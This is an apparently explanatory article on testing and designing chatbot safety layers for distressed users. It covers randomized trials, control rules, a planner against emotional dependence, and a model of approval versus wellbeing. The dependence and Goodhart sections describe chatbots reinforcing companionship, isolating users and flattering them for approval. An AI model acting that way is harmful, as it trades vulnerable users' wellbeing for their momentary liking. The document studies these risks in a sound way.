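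The designers kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 10% and 80%. Without those limits, the algorithm might have settled on a choice too early and stopped collecting the evidence needed to correct it. The limits also let the researchers later compare moments with and without a suggestion.

A partly random algorithm will treat people differently even if it has learned nothing about them. *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses resampling to assess whether the HeartSteps algorithm had really adapted to its users. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* sets out a year-long trial, which is long enough to follow fading effects well beyond six weeks. Participants are randomized repeatedly, and all of them use the app, with no separate control group.

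### Newer trials

A much larger trial compared whole strategies for sending messages. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to one of four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages. The other three received messages from the same set of 155, chosen at random for one group, by fixed rules based on a survey for another, and by a learning algorithm for the third. The researchers, most of them at Google, analysed the 7,711 people who met the entry criteria and had enough step data.

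| Group | Extra daily steps compared with no messages, month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages | 78 (not significant) | 63 (not significant) |
| Fixed rules | 58 (not significant) | 75 (not significant) |
| Learning algorithm | 296 | 210 |

This is good evidence that adapting messages to people's responses can help. In the first month, the algorithm also did significantly better than random messages and fixed rules. By the second month, its lead over them had shrunk, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

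The group that received no messages also walked more, going from about 5,600 steps a day before the study to 6,050 in the first month, which shows why a trial needs a comparison group. Had Lee and colleagues measured only the algorithm's group before and after, they would have credited the messages with an increase that would mostly have happened without them. Evaluating a chatbot that intervenes when people feel at their worst poses the same problem, since many bad nights pass on their own.

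Some 2026 research uses repeated randomization in areas closer to chatbot safety. *Personalizing digital mental health* describes a 60-day trial of text messages based on two kinds of talking therapy. Each day, participants had a one-in-seven chance of getting no message and otherwise got one of six types, such as advice on helpful thinking or tolerating distress. Three hours later, they rated their mood from 1 to 9. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources* describes planned trials on a mental health screening website. At two points where visitors tend to leave, the site will randomly show either its standard content or material meant to keep them engaged. Atluri (2026) reports that tailored texts increased heart patients' activity early in a rehabilitation programme, but neither the type of text nor the type of patient explained the effect.

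None of these trials randomizes how a chatbot responds to someone in danger. The experiment by Nepal and colleagues on refused referrals is closer in subject, but it measured what chatbots did, not what people did next. It also checked replies against principles from clinical guidelines, expert consensus and the training of people who help others in crisis, such as naming a specific source of help, asking what makes it hard to get, and persisting more when the danger is greater. These principles are sensible, and a trial could test each one by randomly varying whether a chatbot follows it.

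Suppose that 10% of users who mention suicidal thoughts contact someone within a day, and that asking about obstacles to doing so would raise this to 12%. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users mention such thoughts in a given week. At that rate, a chatbot with a million users could fill both groups in about five weeks if different people mentioned them each week.

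Measuring the outcome would be harder, because the chatbot has no record of whether a user phoned a friend and would have to ask. Randomization does not solve the problem of missing answers if the intervention affects who responds. If a clumsy check-in drives away the users it annoys, those who stay and answer the survey may look better off. A company should therefore report how many people in each group did not respond.

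A break reminder would be easier to test, because the chatbot could show one at random during long sessions and record whether the person stopped within ten minutes. That would show whether reminders end sessions, but the company would still need to ask whether people slept better or opened another app.

### The same conversation with and without a safety layer

Simulated users let researchers run the same conversation twice, which is impossible with real people. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test a safety layer made by Sword Health, which employs most of them.

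The layer has three parts. A small classifier reads each user message along with the earlier conversation and looks for a risk of harm to the user or others. If it finds one, a larger language model checks whether the risk is real or, for example, a figure of speech. If the larger model confirms the risk, the layer gives the chatbot instructions on how to respond. When the signs are ambiguous, the layer tells the chatbot to ask for clarification first.

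The researchers created 200 simulated patients from posts in which people described their mental health, and had each one talk to GPT-5-chat and to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Each conversation began with the layer on. At the first confirmed risk, the researchers split the conversation into two versions with the same history, and continued one with the layer and the other without it. Five psychologists rated the responses without knowing that they were comparing two conditions.

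| Model | Appropriate response to risk, layer off | Layer on | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% | 88.5% | 25.6 (7.2 to 50.0) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% | 87.5% | 59.2 (39.3 to 73.5) |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and conversations. The layer mainly reduced responses that were too weak for the risk, with no clear increase in excessive ones. The psychologists also judged whether the chatbot had kept its connection with the patient. The layer improved this connection for Qwen and made no clear difference for GPT-5-chat. The psychologists agreed only moderately on whether a response was appropriate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43) and less on connection (0.30).

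The shared history makes this a strong test of whether the layer changes what the chatbot writes, because neither the patient's background nor anything said earlier can explain the difference. But some of the improvement is almost guaranteed, since the layer instructs the chatbot to respond according to clinical safety guidelines and the psychologists rated roughly how well it did that. The result confirms that the chatbot follows the instructions and that experts like the outcome, which is useful to know before trying the layer on patients.

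Testing with a simulated patient doesn't show how people would respond. The patient was a language model that also determined when its story was finished. A real patient might have a friend to call or a reason to hide their feelings, and the simulated one had neither. A psychologist's approval doesn't show whether people will follow advice, either. Nobody in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues reported following a helpline referral, though a psychologist could have approved of every one.

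The comparison also leaves out the effect of false alarms, because the psychologists did not rate how the chatbot treated patients after one. The layer flagged 92% of the conversations that at least one psychologist considered risky, but it flagged 15% of the safe ones too. The safe stories came from mental health posts, so a general chatbot might have a lower rate of false alarms, but it would have far more safe conversations.

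Simulation is most useful when developers keep correcting it with data from real trials. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the HeartSteps team built simulated users from the first trial's data and used them to choose the algorithm for the next trial, V2. The simulation did not match V2 exactly, because V2 was for people with high blood pressure in Seattle, the first trial took place in Michigan, and the original wristband was no longer on sale. The team used data from V2 to update the simulation for the following version. A chatbot company could do the same with simulated patients, but only if it also measured how real users responded.

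### When withholding help would be wrong

A trial that sometimes withholds the intervention is easy to justify when the intervention is a suggestion to stretch, but much harder to justify when someone has described a plan to kill themselves. Researchers generally accept random assignment only when there is real uncertainty about which option is better, a condition called equipoise. They should not randomize whether a person in immediate danger gets a crisis number.

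Much of what a safety layer does has uncertain benefits. For example, nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be after a user declines a referral, so it would be reasonable to randomize whether it repeats the referral a fifth time. Giving everyone the same untested response also has risks, because an unhelpful response would reach everyone and there would be no comparison group to reveal the problem.

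Micro-randomized trials already have ways to protect participants. HeartSteps never sent a suggestion if its sensors indicated that someone might be driving, and some parts of the app, such as the step tracker, were available to everyone. A chatbot trial could likewise show crisis information to every user who mentions suicide and randomize only any additional response. It could also always intervene when the estimated risk is very high, never intervene when it is very low, and randomize in between. But a trial can't measure the effect of intervening in situations where it always intervenes, and those may matter most.

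Several other designs can provide evidence without denying anyone help:

- **Varying the wording or timing.** Everyone gets a referral, but the chatbot randomly chooses between, say, giving the number at once and asking first what has put the person off calling. This shows which version works better, though not whether either is better than nothing.
- **A staggered rollout.** A company that cannot launch a feature everywhere at once can choose the order at random. If human reviewers can handle only a tenth of users in the first month, a lottery is also a fair way to allocate them. The company should compare groups in the same week, because a new model or a holiday could change everyone's behaviour. Once everybody has the feature, the comparison ends, so slow effects are easy to miss.
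- **A comparison near a threshold.** Suppose a layer alerts a human when a risk score reaches 80. Users who score 79 and 81 are probably very similar, but only the latter trigger an alert. If the share still distressed a week later rises steadily from 30% at a score of 70 to 34% at 79, and then drops to 29% at 80, the alert has probably reduced distress by about five points.

The threshold method needs many users with scores near the cut-off, and the alert must be the only thing that changes there. If a score of 80 also triggers a crisis banner, the drop could be due to the alert or the banner. The result also applies only to people near the cut-off. An alert that helps someone with a score of 80 might help someone with a score of 99 much more, or come too late for them.

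### Why a better next message may not mean a better month

A safety layer can measure the user's next message within seconds, but the intervention is meant to improve someone's life over weeks or months. Qian and colleagues give several reasons why an effect on an early outcome may not carry over to a later one. The early effect may be too small to matter, or the early outcome may not lead to the later one as the designers assumed. People may also compensate, as when someone who walks after a prompt walks less for the rest of the day. Similarly, someone who talks a problem through with a chatbot may then not call a friend.

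Repeated interventions can also make each other less effective. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) includes a model of this kind of burden. Suppose that each check-in raises a person's score for the month by one point, but each consecutive pair lowers it by one point because it feels like nagging. If the layer checks in at a randomly chosen share *p* of its decision points, one more check-in has a probability *p* of following another and the same probability of coming just before one, so its average effect on the month is 1 − 2*p*. This is a gain of 0.6 points at *p* = 0.2 and a loss of 0.2 points at *p* = 0.6.

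A trial that measured only the effect on the next message could miss the loss. If the annoyance appears right after the second of two check-ins, the immediate effect of a check-in is 1 − *p*, because any annoyance from the next check-in has not happened yet. At *p* = 0.6, the trial would show a gain of 0.4 points for a check-in that makes the month worse. An intervention can also reduce later chances to help, because a user who feels watched may stop mentioning the distress that the layer responds to.

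Qian tested whether the suggestions in the first HeartSteps trial had a longer-term effect. He estimated how sending a suggestion during the first five weeks, compared with not sending it, changed average daily steps in week six. The estimate was 69 extra steps a day, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −107 to 245, so the trial did not detect a lasting effect. The estimate for a suggestion at the very start was larger, at 344 steps, but its interval also included zero. Early suggestions may help people form a habit, as Qian proposes, although 344 steps a day would be a surprisingly large effect for a single notification.

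Gains sometimes last. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that challenges people's beliefs about a breakup. After seven days, its users were less distressed than a control group that only answered questionnaires. An exploratory survey at one month found a smaller advantage. Both groups had continued to improve, so the session may have helped people recover sooner without greatly changing how well they eventually recovered. Even a week of less distress is a benefit.

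The HeartSteps V2 algorithm was designed to increase steps in the next 30 minutes. Gazi and colleagues cite newer evidence that long-term activity depends more on how people feel about exercise than on short bursts of it. The next version, V3, will therefore use people's feelings about physical activity as its outcome and pair walking suggestions with something pleasant. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be to track whether people feel able to turn to someone they know, as well as whether their next message is calmer.

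*Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* describes micro-randomized trials and ordinary trials as complementary. Micro-randomized trials measure short-term responses to single interventions, while ordinary trials measure the effect of a whole programme over time. A study can include both. BariFit, a 120-day trial for people who had undergone weight-loss surgery, randomized activity suggestions five times a day but assigned each person to one method of setting step goals throughout. A chatbot company could randomize the wording of each check-in while assigning each user to one complete decision rule for a month, then compare the groups' wellbeing.

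The long-term part of such a study needs far more people than the short-term part. The first HeartSteps trial could measure the half hour after each of more than 6,000 eligible decision points, but it could measure the sixth week for only 37 people. PEARL analysed 7,711 people to detect a difference of about 200 steps a day in the second month. Chatbot companies have enough users for a trial of that size, but they would have to keep the decision rules fixed for a month and then ask people how they are.

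## Deciding when and how strongly to intervene

A trial can show which of two decision rules leaves people better off, but someone has to write the rules first. Control engineers have a standard set of such rules, from a single cut-off to controllers that plan several steps ahead, and they know how each tends to fail.

### Simple rules

The simplest rule is a single threshold. For example, a safety layer might estimate a user's distress on a scale from 0 to 10, and the chatbot might switch from its usual brisk style to a gentler one whenever the estimate is above 6.

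When the layer estimates the probability *p* that a user needs help, the best threshold for acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Acting is worthwhile when *p* times the harm of ignoring someone who needs help is greater than (1 − *p*) times the harm of bothering someone who doesn't. If the first harm is nine times the second, as it might be for a quick "Are you all right?", the chatbot should ask whenever *p* is above 10%. If messaging a user's friend needlessly does as much harm as failing to message one when the user needs help, the layer should wait until *p* is above 50%.

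Each intervention therefore needs its own threshold, which also depends on how well the intervention works. If the question helps only half of the people who need help, staying silent does half as much harm, so the threshold for asking rises from 10% to about 18%.

A single threshold causes trouble when the estimate hovers around it. With a threshold of 6, a user whose estimates run 5.8, 6.3, 5.9, 6.2 would get alternating brisk and gentle replies, although nothing about them had really changed. The usual solution is to use two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis. The chatbot might become gentle when the estimate rises above 7 and return to normal only when it falls below 4. However, it may then stay gentle for a long time with someone whose estimate has settled at 5 and who would like a straight answer.

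Another way to stop the flickering is to wait until a change has lasted. YourMove, the walking trial in *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention*, does this. Its controller treats a person as having a stable habit once they have walked at least 9,500 steps on six of the previous seven days, and then offers fewer reward points. One unusual day makes little difference to most people. But the same requirement applies to gaining and keeping that status, so someone who misses the target every fifth day would qualify for three days, lose the status for two, and repeat. A looser requirement for keeping the status would fix that.

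A proportional rule strengthens the response as the deviation from the target grows. If distress is slightly above the target, the chatbot adds a sentence acknowledging it. If distress is well above the target, the chatbot stops giving advice and asks how the person is coping. If it is higher still, the chatbot suggests someone to call. A small error in the distress estimate therefore changes the response only slightly.

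However, a proportional rule reduces support as the person improves, so it never fully offsets a lasting problem. For example, a divorce might keep someone's distress 6 points above the target without support, and each unit of support from a chatbot might lower distress by one point. If the chatbot gives one unit for every point that distress remains above the target, distress settles 3 points above it. Giving two units per point still leaves distress 2 points too high. The simplified cruise control described earlier ran slightly slow on the flat for the same reason.

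An accumulating rule, which engineers call integral control, responds to the sum of past deviations. As long as any deviation remains, the sum and the response keep growing, which eventually removes the deviation that the proportional rule leaves. The rule also responds to a user whose measurements are slightly low every day for a month but never cross a threshold.

A running total of a user's deviations from a target can stay high after the user has recovered. For example, a layer might have a target of 3, add each message's deviation to the total, and suggest outside help whenever the total is above 10. If a user spends ten messages at 7, the total reaches 40. If the user then calms down to 2, the total falls by only one point a message, so the chatbot keeps suggesting outside help for another 29 messages. Engineers call this windup and usually prevent it by capping the total. With a cap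 of 15, the unnecessary suggestions would stop after four messages.

### How delay turns a good correction into a bad one

All of these rules work best with current readings of the user's state, but the readings are often slightly out of date. In the therapy avatar Mind Companion, for example, a reading can influence only the reply after the one in progress. Smoothing the readings adds more delay, and people may take several messages to calm down even when a reply was exactly right.

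The effect is easiest to see with a quantity that can be wrong in both directions. Let *x* be how far a user's agitation is from a comfortable level. Above zero the person is worked up, and below zero the exchange has become so flat that they feel brushed off. Each reply tries to remove a fraction *K* of the last measured deviation:

*x* next turn = *x* now − *K* × last measured *x*

With no delay, the last measured *x* is the current one, so each turn multiplies the deviation by 1 − *K*. If *K* is 0.8, a fifth of the deviation remains after one turn. If *K* is 1.5, the correction overshoots, but the swings shrink, so a deviation of 10 becomes −5, then 2.5. The swings grow if *K* is above 2. At 2.5, for example, a deviation of 10 becomes −15, then 22.5.

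In this example, *K* is still 0.8, but the readings now arrive late. The user is at zero until something upsets them by 10 points at turn 0.

| Turn | No delay | One-turn delay | Two-turn delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −14 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | −10.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
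| 9 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

In the last column, the first correction arrives at turn 3. It removes 8 points and leaves 2, as the designer intended. But the next two readings are also 10s, measured before the correction took effect, so the layer subtracts 8 points twice more and leaves the user at −14. It then detects that the user has gone flat and overcorrects in the other direction.

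For example, each of a chatbot's replies might be a reasonable response to an earlier message but come too late. A user writes angrily about a row with their brother, and the chatbot carries on cheerfully about dinner for two messages. It then becomes soothing, which helps. But it grows more soothing still, telling the user to breathe slowly and asking nothing, and they start answering in single words. Several messages later, it begins pressing them about the row just as they have stopped thinking about it, which leaves them angrier than they were at the start.

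The loop is stable for *K* below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a one-turn delay, and below about 0.62 with a two-turn delay. The one-turn limit can be derived by assuming that the deviation is multiplied by some number *z* every turn. Substituting this into the rule gives *z*² = *z* − *K*, whose two solutions multiply to *K*. Once *K* is above 0.25, the solutions are complex numbers of size √*K*, so the deviation swings back and forth, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √*K* a turn. The swings shrink only if *K* is below 1. At 0.8 they shrink by just 11% a turn, so the values in the middle column settle slowly.

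For a delay of *d* turns, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)), with the angle in radians. At a delay of ten turns, it is about 0.15. Avoiding overshoot altogether requires even gentler corrections, with *K* no higher than 1 for no delay, 0.25 for a delay of one turn and 0.15 for a delay of two.

The designer does not fully control *K*, because it depends on both the strength of the reply and the sensitivity of the person. A reply meant to remove half of the deviation may remove all of it in someone who reacts twice as strongly as expected. That would be ideal with no delay, but with a one-turn delay the person would swing back and forth indefinitely, and with a two-turn delay the swings would grow. A rule tuned on the average user can therefore be unstable for the most sensitive users.

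One remedy is to wait for a correction to take effect before making another. *Healthy Mom Zone Adaptive Intervention With a Novel Control System* (Downs, Pauley and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme that helps pregnant women with overweight or obesity limit weight gain. Its controller can add guided exercise or help with healthy eating, but it must leave at least two weeks between most changes and three weeks between the second and third. Waiting suits body weight but not a message about suicide, where responding late is a much worse mistake than showing too much concern, so a designer should handle immediate danger outside this loop.

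The layer can also keep track of corrections that its readings do not yet reflect. In the two-turn example, when the second outdated reading of 10 arrives, the layer could subtract the 8 points it has already removed, estimate that the user is now at about 2, and take off only 1.6. The deviation would then run 10, 10, 10, 2, 0.4, with no overshoot. This requires a model of how the person responds.

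### Planning several steps and taking one

Model predictive control, or MPC, makes full use of such a model. At every step, the controller does the following:

1. It estimates the person's current state.
2. It uses the model to predict what would happen over the next several steps under different sequences of actions.
3. It finds the sequence with the lowest total cost.
4. It carries out only the first action in that sequence.
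5. It measures the response and plans again from the beginning.

For a walking app, a simplified version of the cost would be

cost = *a* × sum of (predicted steps − target)² + *b* × sum of (change in the daily goal)²

A large *a* makes the controller push harder towards the target, and a large *b* keeps it from raising and lowering the goal abruptly. The designer can also set strict limits, such as a maximum number of reward points a day. Replanning matters because the model will always be somewhat wrong, and each new measurement limits how far the plan can drift from the person's real condition.

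A planner can also choose actions that a one-step rule would never pick. When a user is lonely at midnight, keeping them company may always lead to the happiest next message. Over a month, it might be better to keep them company tonight and ask tomorrow about the friend they mentioned.

Daniel Rivera, a control engineer at Arizona State University, has worked on MPC for human behaviour for more than 15 years. Nandola and Rivera (2010) simulated a controller for a programme for at-risk children, using a "hybrid" form of MPC that can combine continuous quantities and discrete decisions. Later work turned to walking. Hekler and colleagues report that activity programmes for older adults add an average of about 620 steps a day, which brings people to around 5,400, below the guideline of at least 7,100.

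*Model Predictive Control Strategies for Optimized mHealth Interventions for Physical Activity* (El Mistiri, Rivera and colleagues, 2022) compared several strategies on simulated walkers. *Data-Driven Mobile Health* (2025) fitted a model to data from one real participant in Just Walk and tested a controller on it in simulation. The controller still performed well when the simulated person differed from its model, as any real person would.

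YourMove tested a controller on people, enrolling 386 inactive adults for a year and assigning half of them to use it. Each of these participants first wore a smartwatch for ten days without goals. The system then varied their daily goals and points over repeated 22-day cycles, regardless of how they responded. Someone who normally walked 4,000 steps might get a goal of 4,000 one day and 8,000 another, with 0 to 500 points for reaching it. The researchers used the results to build a personal model of how goals and points affected each participant's walking.

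After that, the controller simulated possible goals and rewards every night, including their effects weeks or months later, and chose the pair most likely to build a habit without making the person give up. When its predictions were wrong, it gave more weight to what the person had responded to recently. If someone had missed five or more of the last seven goals, the next goal could be at most 2,000 steps above their recent daily average. Similarly, after a user has declined several suggestions, a chatbot could suggest a smaller step, such as texting one friend instead of booking a therapist.

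The comparison group had a fixed goal of 10,000 steps and a fixed reward. The researchers expected results by early 2026, but there seems to be no published report of them yet. Even a clear success would not show that the controller was responsible, because its group also got a tool for experimenting with their own exercise strategies, as well as daily questions about things like stress.

The best published result from this line of work comes from a much simpler rule. In an earlier version of Healthy Mom Zone, staff plotted each woman's weight by hand and intensified the programme only if her weight gain was above the guidelines. In a trial with 31 women, those in the programme gained 21% less weight on average than the control group. The result is encouraging for adaptive programmes in general, but the trial was small and did not compare the rule with a fixed programme of the same content.

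The new version replaces the hand-drawn plots with model predictive control (MPC), which acts on a woman's predicted weight and can keep predicting when she misses a weigh-in. *An Optimized Behavioral Intervention for Managing Gestational Weight Gain* (Khan, Campregher and colleagues, 2025) reports a case study in which MPC did better than a conventional if-then rule. Downs and colleagues have tried the new system with ten women for 28 days, mainly to check that the technology worked and that the women would use it. They are now running a trial with 144 women and expect to publish after January 2028.

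*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), by researchers outside the group, likewise observes that this research typically measures performance in simulation. The learning algorithm in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, the large Fitbit trial described earlier, got people walking more, but it was not MPC. So there is decent evidence for adapting to people, but almost none yet that planning ahead with a personal model works better than a sensible simple rule.

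A chatbot company has no personal model of a first-time user, but it could start with several plausible models and choose replies that would be safe under all of them.

### A planner for emotional dependence

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, take this approach to people who gradually come to depend on a chatbot emotionally. They divide the relationship into five stages:

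- Stage 0: the user treats the chatbot as a tool.
- Stage 1: the user attributes thoughts and feelings to it.
- Stage 2: the user changes their own behaviour to suit its apparent social role.
- Stage 3: the user's emotional attachment extends into daily life.
- Stage 4: the chatbot displaces human relationships.

Only stage 4 counts as harm. At each turn the system picks one of five reply strategies, and a language model then writes the reply.

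| Strategy | Pressure towards dependence | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce companionship | +2 | 1.00 |
| Validate neutrally | +1 | 0.80 |
| Stay on the task | 0 | 0.60 |
| Challenge the user's claims | −1 | 0.45 |
| Redirect the user to other people | −2 | 0.25 |

The usefulness scores are assumptions. The highest, for "Reinforce companionship", is hard to defend because that category includes replies that isolate users or try to keep them from leaving, as well as warm ones. The scores make sense as a rough guide to what users might like in the moment, but they do not measure what is good for them.

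The system cannot observe the stage directly. It looks for four cues in each message, such as a personal disclosure or a sign that the user is replacing people with the chatbot, and uses Bayesian updating to revise the probability of each stage. It does this separately for three candidate models of the user, whose parameters differ from a central estimate by up to 25%. Each candidate model uses a different language model to read the cues.

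The safety rule concerns plans, meaning sequences of strategies for the next few turns. For each candidate model, the system calculates the probability that the user stays out of stage 4 for the next eight turns if the chatbot follows the plan and then redirects the user to other people for the remaining turns. A plan is acceptable if

lowest probability of staying safe, across the candidate models ≥ 1 − δ

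Here δ is the risk the designer will accept. With δ = 0.05, a plan must have at least a 95% chance of staying safe under every model. If the three models gave 97%, 96% and 93%, the system would reject the plan, even though the average is above 95%.

The chatbot may use a reply if at least one acceptable plan starts with it. A driver can keep accelerating towards a red light as long as the brakes could still stop the car in time. Similarly, the chatbot can give a companionable reply as long as it could still change course afterwards in time to avoid trouble. In control engineering, the set of states from which some course of action avoids trouble is called a safe set.

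Several replies may pass this check, so the system must also rank them. It gives every acceptable plan a weight that rises with the plan's probability of staying safe and its total usefulness, then picks the reply whose plans have the largest combined weight. This favours replies that leave many good options open over those that lead to one excellent plan. The number of possible plans grows from 25 over two turns to 78,125 over seven, so Picano and Niyato trained a neural network to estimate the totals. The network agreed with the exact calculation in about 91–100% of the situations they checked, and the harm rates were almost the same.

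### What happened in the simulation

Picano and Niyato simulated 600 conversations of 30 turns for each decision rule, split equally among users of low, medium and high susceptibility. When the chatbot stays on the task, a user of low susceptibility has a 4.8% chance of moving up a stage in the relationship and a 15% chance of moving down. For a highly susceptible user, the chances are 9.6% and 8.8%, so the relationship is slightly more likely to deepen than to recede even without encouragement. When the chatbot reinforces companionship, moving up is 7.4 times as likely.

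These are the results with two-turn plans and δ = 0.05. The harm column is the share of conversations that ever reached stage 4.

| Decision rule | Harm | Average usefulness | Turns spent redirecting the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reinforce companionship | 99.83% | 1.000 | 0% |
| Modelled on deployed chatbots | 67.67% | 0.757 | 10.3% |
| Redirect when a late stage seems likely | 4.33% | 0.670 | 44.0% |
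| Redirect when accumulated risk is high | 5.33% | 0.668 | 44.2% |
| Filter using only the latest message | 2.67% | 0.665 | 27.7% |
| Filter with memory | 3.33% | 0.675 | 20.9% |
| Planner | 2.67% | 0.670 | 18.4% |

The planner prevented no more harm than the filter that looked at one message at a time. Both let 16 of the 600 conversations reach stage 4. With so few cases, the 95% interval for each runs from about 1.6% to 4.3%, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The planner redirected users less often than the filter, though. The two rules in the middle, which are chatbot versions of the threshold and accumulating rules described earlier, redirected users more than twice as often as the planner without preventing more harm.

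The 67.67% figure is weak evidence about real products. It comes from a rule that selects a reinforcing or validating reply 70% of the time, a share loosely based on reported rates of sycophancy. Nobody measured how often users of real products reach stage 4.

Planning helped much more when Picano and Niyato made redirection weaker, by changing its pressure from −2 to −1.

| Setting (δ = 0.05) | Harm with the planner | Harm with the memory filter |
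|---|---|---|
| Strong redirection, two-turn plans | 2.67% | 3.33% |
| Strong redirection, seven-turn plans | 0.17% | 0.50% |
| Weak redirection, two-turn plans | 2.67% | 17.83% |
| Weak redirection, seven-turn plans | 0.17% | 9.00% |

The average usefulness of the two rules differs by no more than 0.005 in every row, so the planner did not achieve this by being less useful than the filter. The filter can let a relationship deepen and still reverse it at stage 3 if redirection is strong, but if redirection is weak, it may be too late by the time the next reply looks risky.

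Redirection may well have only a weak effect in practice, since nobody in the crisis survey by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline. But asking a user "have you told your sister about this?" may work better than giving them a phone number.

With strong redirection, lengthening the plan from two turns to seven reduced the planner's harmful conversations from 16 to one, but lowered its usefulness from 0.670 to 0.624. The reduction in harm came from how the planner ranked replies. The safety check did not become stricter, since a rule that chose the most useful reply that passed the check had 6.33% harm at both lengths.

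Accepting more risk made the chatbot only slightly more useful. With two-turn plans and strong redirection, raising δ from 0.02 to 0.20 increased harm from 1.17% to 16.5% and usefulness from 0.654 to 0.687. Always following the safest plan produced no harm, but the chatbot answered nearly everything by sending the user to someone else, and its usefulness was about 0.25.

The planner achieved these results even though its best guess about the user's stage was wrong in 44.1% of turns. A guess based only on the latest message would have been wrong in 65.5%. The planner could still work because it uses the probabilities of all five stages, not just the likeliest. If a user is probably at stage 2 but has a 30% chance of being at stage 3, the planner takes that 30% into account.

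### What the guarantee depends on

At each turn, the safety rule requires that some plan exists with at least a 95% chance of safety over the next eight turns. This does not guarantee that at most 5% of users will come to harm, because the conversations lasted 30 turns and small risks can add up as the chatbot replans at each one. For this reason, more than 5% of users came to harm under the rule that always chose the most useful permitted reply. The bound also did not hold on turns when no reply passed the check, which were 5.1% of turns for the two-turn planner.

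The bound applies only to the candidate models. It holds for a real user only if that user is no riskier than the worst of the three models and the system reads the cues about as well as the models assume. Varying the parameters by 25% covers some uncertainty about how strongly people respond, but not the possibility that they respond in a different way. The simulation could not test that possibility because its users had the same five stages that the planner uses and moved between them by the same kind of rule.

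Picano and Niyato make two further assumptions so that they can check a partial plan without trying every way of completing it. First, a user at a higher stage is always at least as likely as one at a lower stage to be beyond any given point on the next turn. Second, a single strategy is the most protective at every stage and under every candidate model. If these assumptions failed only in the calculation, the system might reject some safe plans, which is tolerable. But if redirection backfires with some real users, the models themselves are wrong. A person who has just confided in the chatbot may hear "talk to your friends about this" as a rejection and move to a companion app that never says it. The planner's emergency fallback would then be the most harmful reply for that person.

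The 7.4 and the base rate of recovery used in the models also come from research on a different problem, conversations with people who had delusions. Picano and Niyato found no published figure for how often a neutral reply deepens a relationship, so they chose 6% a turn. With companionable replies, a simulated user of medium susceptibility moves up a stage about every two messages and could go from asking for help with a spreadsheet to giving up on friends in about ten messages. For real people this presumably takes weeks or months. A slower process would give the system many more messages at each stage, which should improve its estimates and might also help the simple filters.

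But the cues may be harder to read in practice. Picano and Niyato used 1,500 messages written by a language model to estimate how often each cue appears, because no public dataset labels messages by relationship stage. They also checked cue detection on 177 real messages, which other language models had labeled. They did not send real users any replies chosen by the planner, and they say the approach still needs validation on data that follow people over time.

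The most useful result for a company choosing a rule now is that the choice depends heavily on how well the protective replies work. Before building a planner, the company could run a randomized trial of one such reply, a suggestion to talk to someone. If the suggestion works well, a simple filter may be enough. If it barely works, the company has a reason to plan ahead and step in earlier, and a stronger reason to find a better suggestion.

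## When people approve of what does not help them

A company that wants a better way to suggest outside help must first decide what counts as better. The easiest measure is user ratings, but people sometimes approve of replies that don't help them or that leave them worse off.

### Goodhart's law and a worked model

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is Goodhart's law, which is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For a chatbot, the regularity is that the replies people like tend to help them, and the pressure is training the model to produce replies people like.

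A small model shows when that goes wrong. Suppose that a reply can help the user (*h*) and can also validate them, meaning that it tells them they are right (*v*). Users like both, but validation has a cost:

approval = *h* + *v*

wellbeing = *h* − *c* × *v*

Here *c* is the harm that each unit of validation does. Both *h* and *v* are measured relative to the average reply, so their means are zero. We assume they are independent and follow the same normal distribution.

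If all you know about a reply is that its approval is *A*, then *h* and *v* add up to *A* and nothing favours one over the other. On average, each is *A*/2. So

expected wellbeing at approval *A* = *A*/2 − *c* × *A*/2 = (1 − *c*)*A*/2

On average, a reply with an approval of 2 raises wellbeing by 0.5 when *c* = 0.5 and lowers it by 0.5 when *c* = 1.5. When *c* is above 1, replies that people like more tend to be worse for them.

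If a company generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest approval, generating more replies makes the effect on wellbeing larger, whether it is good or bad. The table gives the expected wellbeing in units of the standard deviation of help.

| Harm per unit of validation (*c*) | Best-liked of 10 replies | Best-liked of 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.09 | +1.77 |
| 0.5 | +0.54 | +0.89 |
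| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.54 | −0.89 |

Selecting for approval can do good and still miss most of the possible gain in wellbeing. With *c* = 0.5, a company choosing among ten replies gains 0.54 in wellbeing by selecting for approval, but would gain 1.72 if it could select for wellbeing itself.

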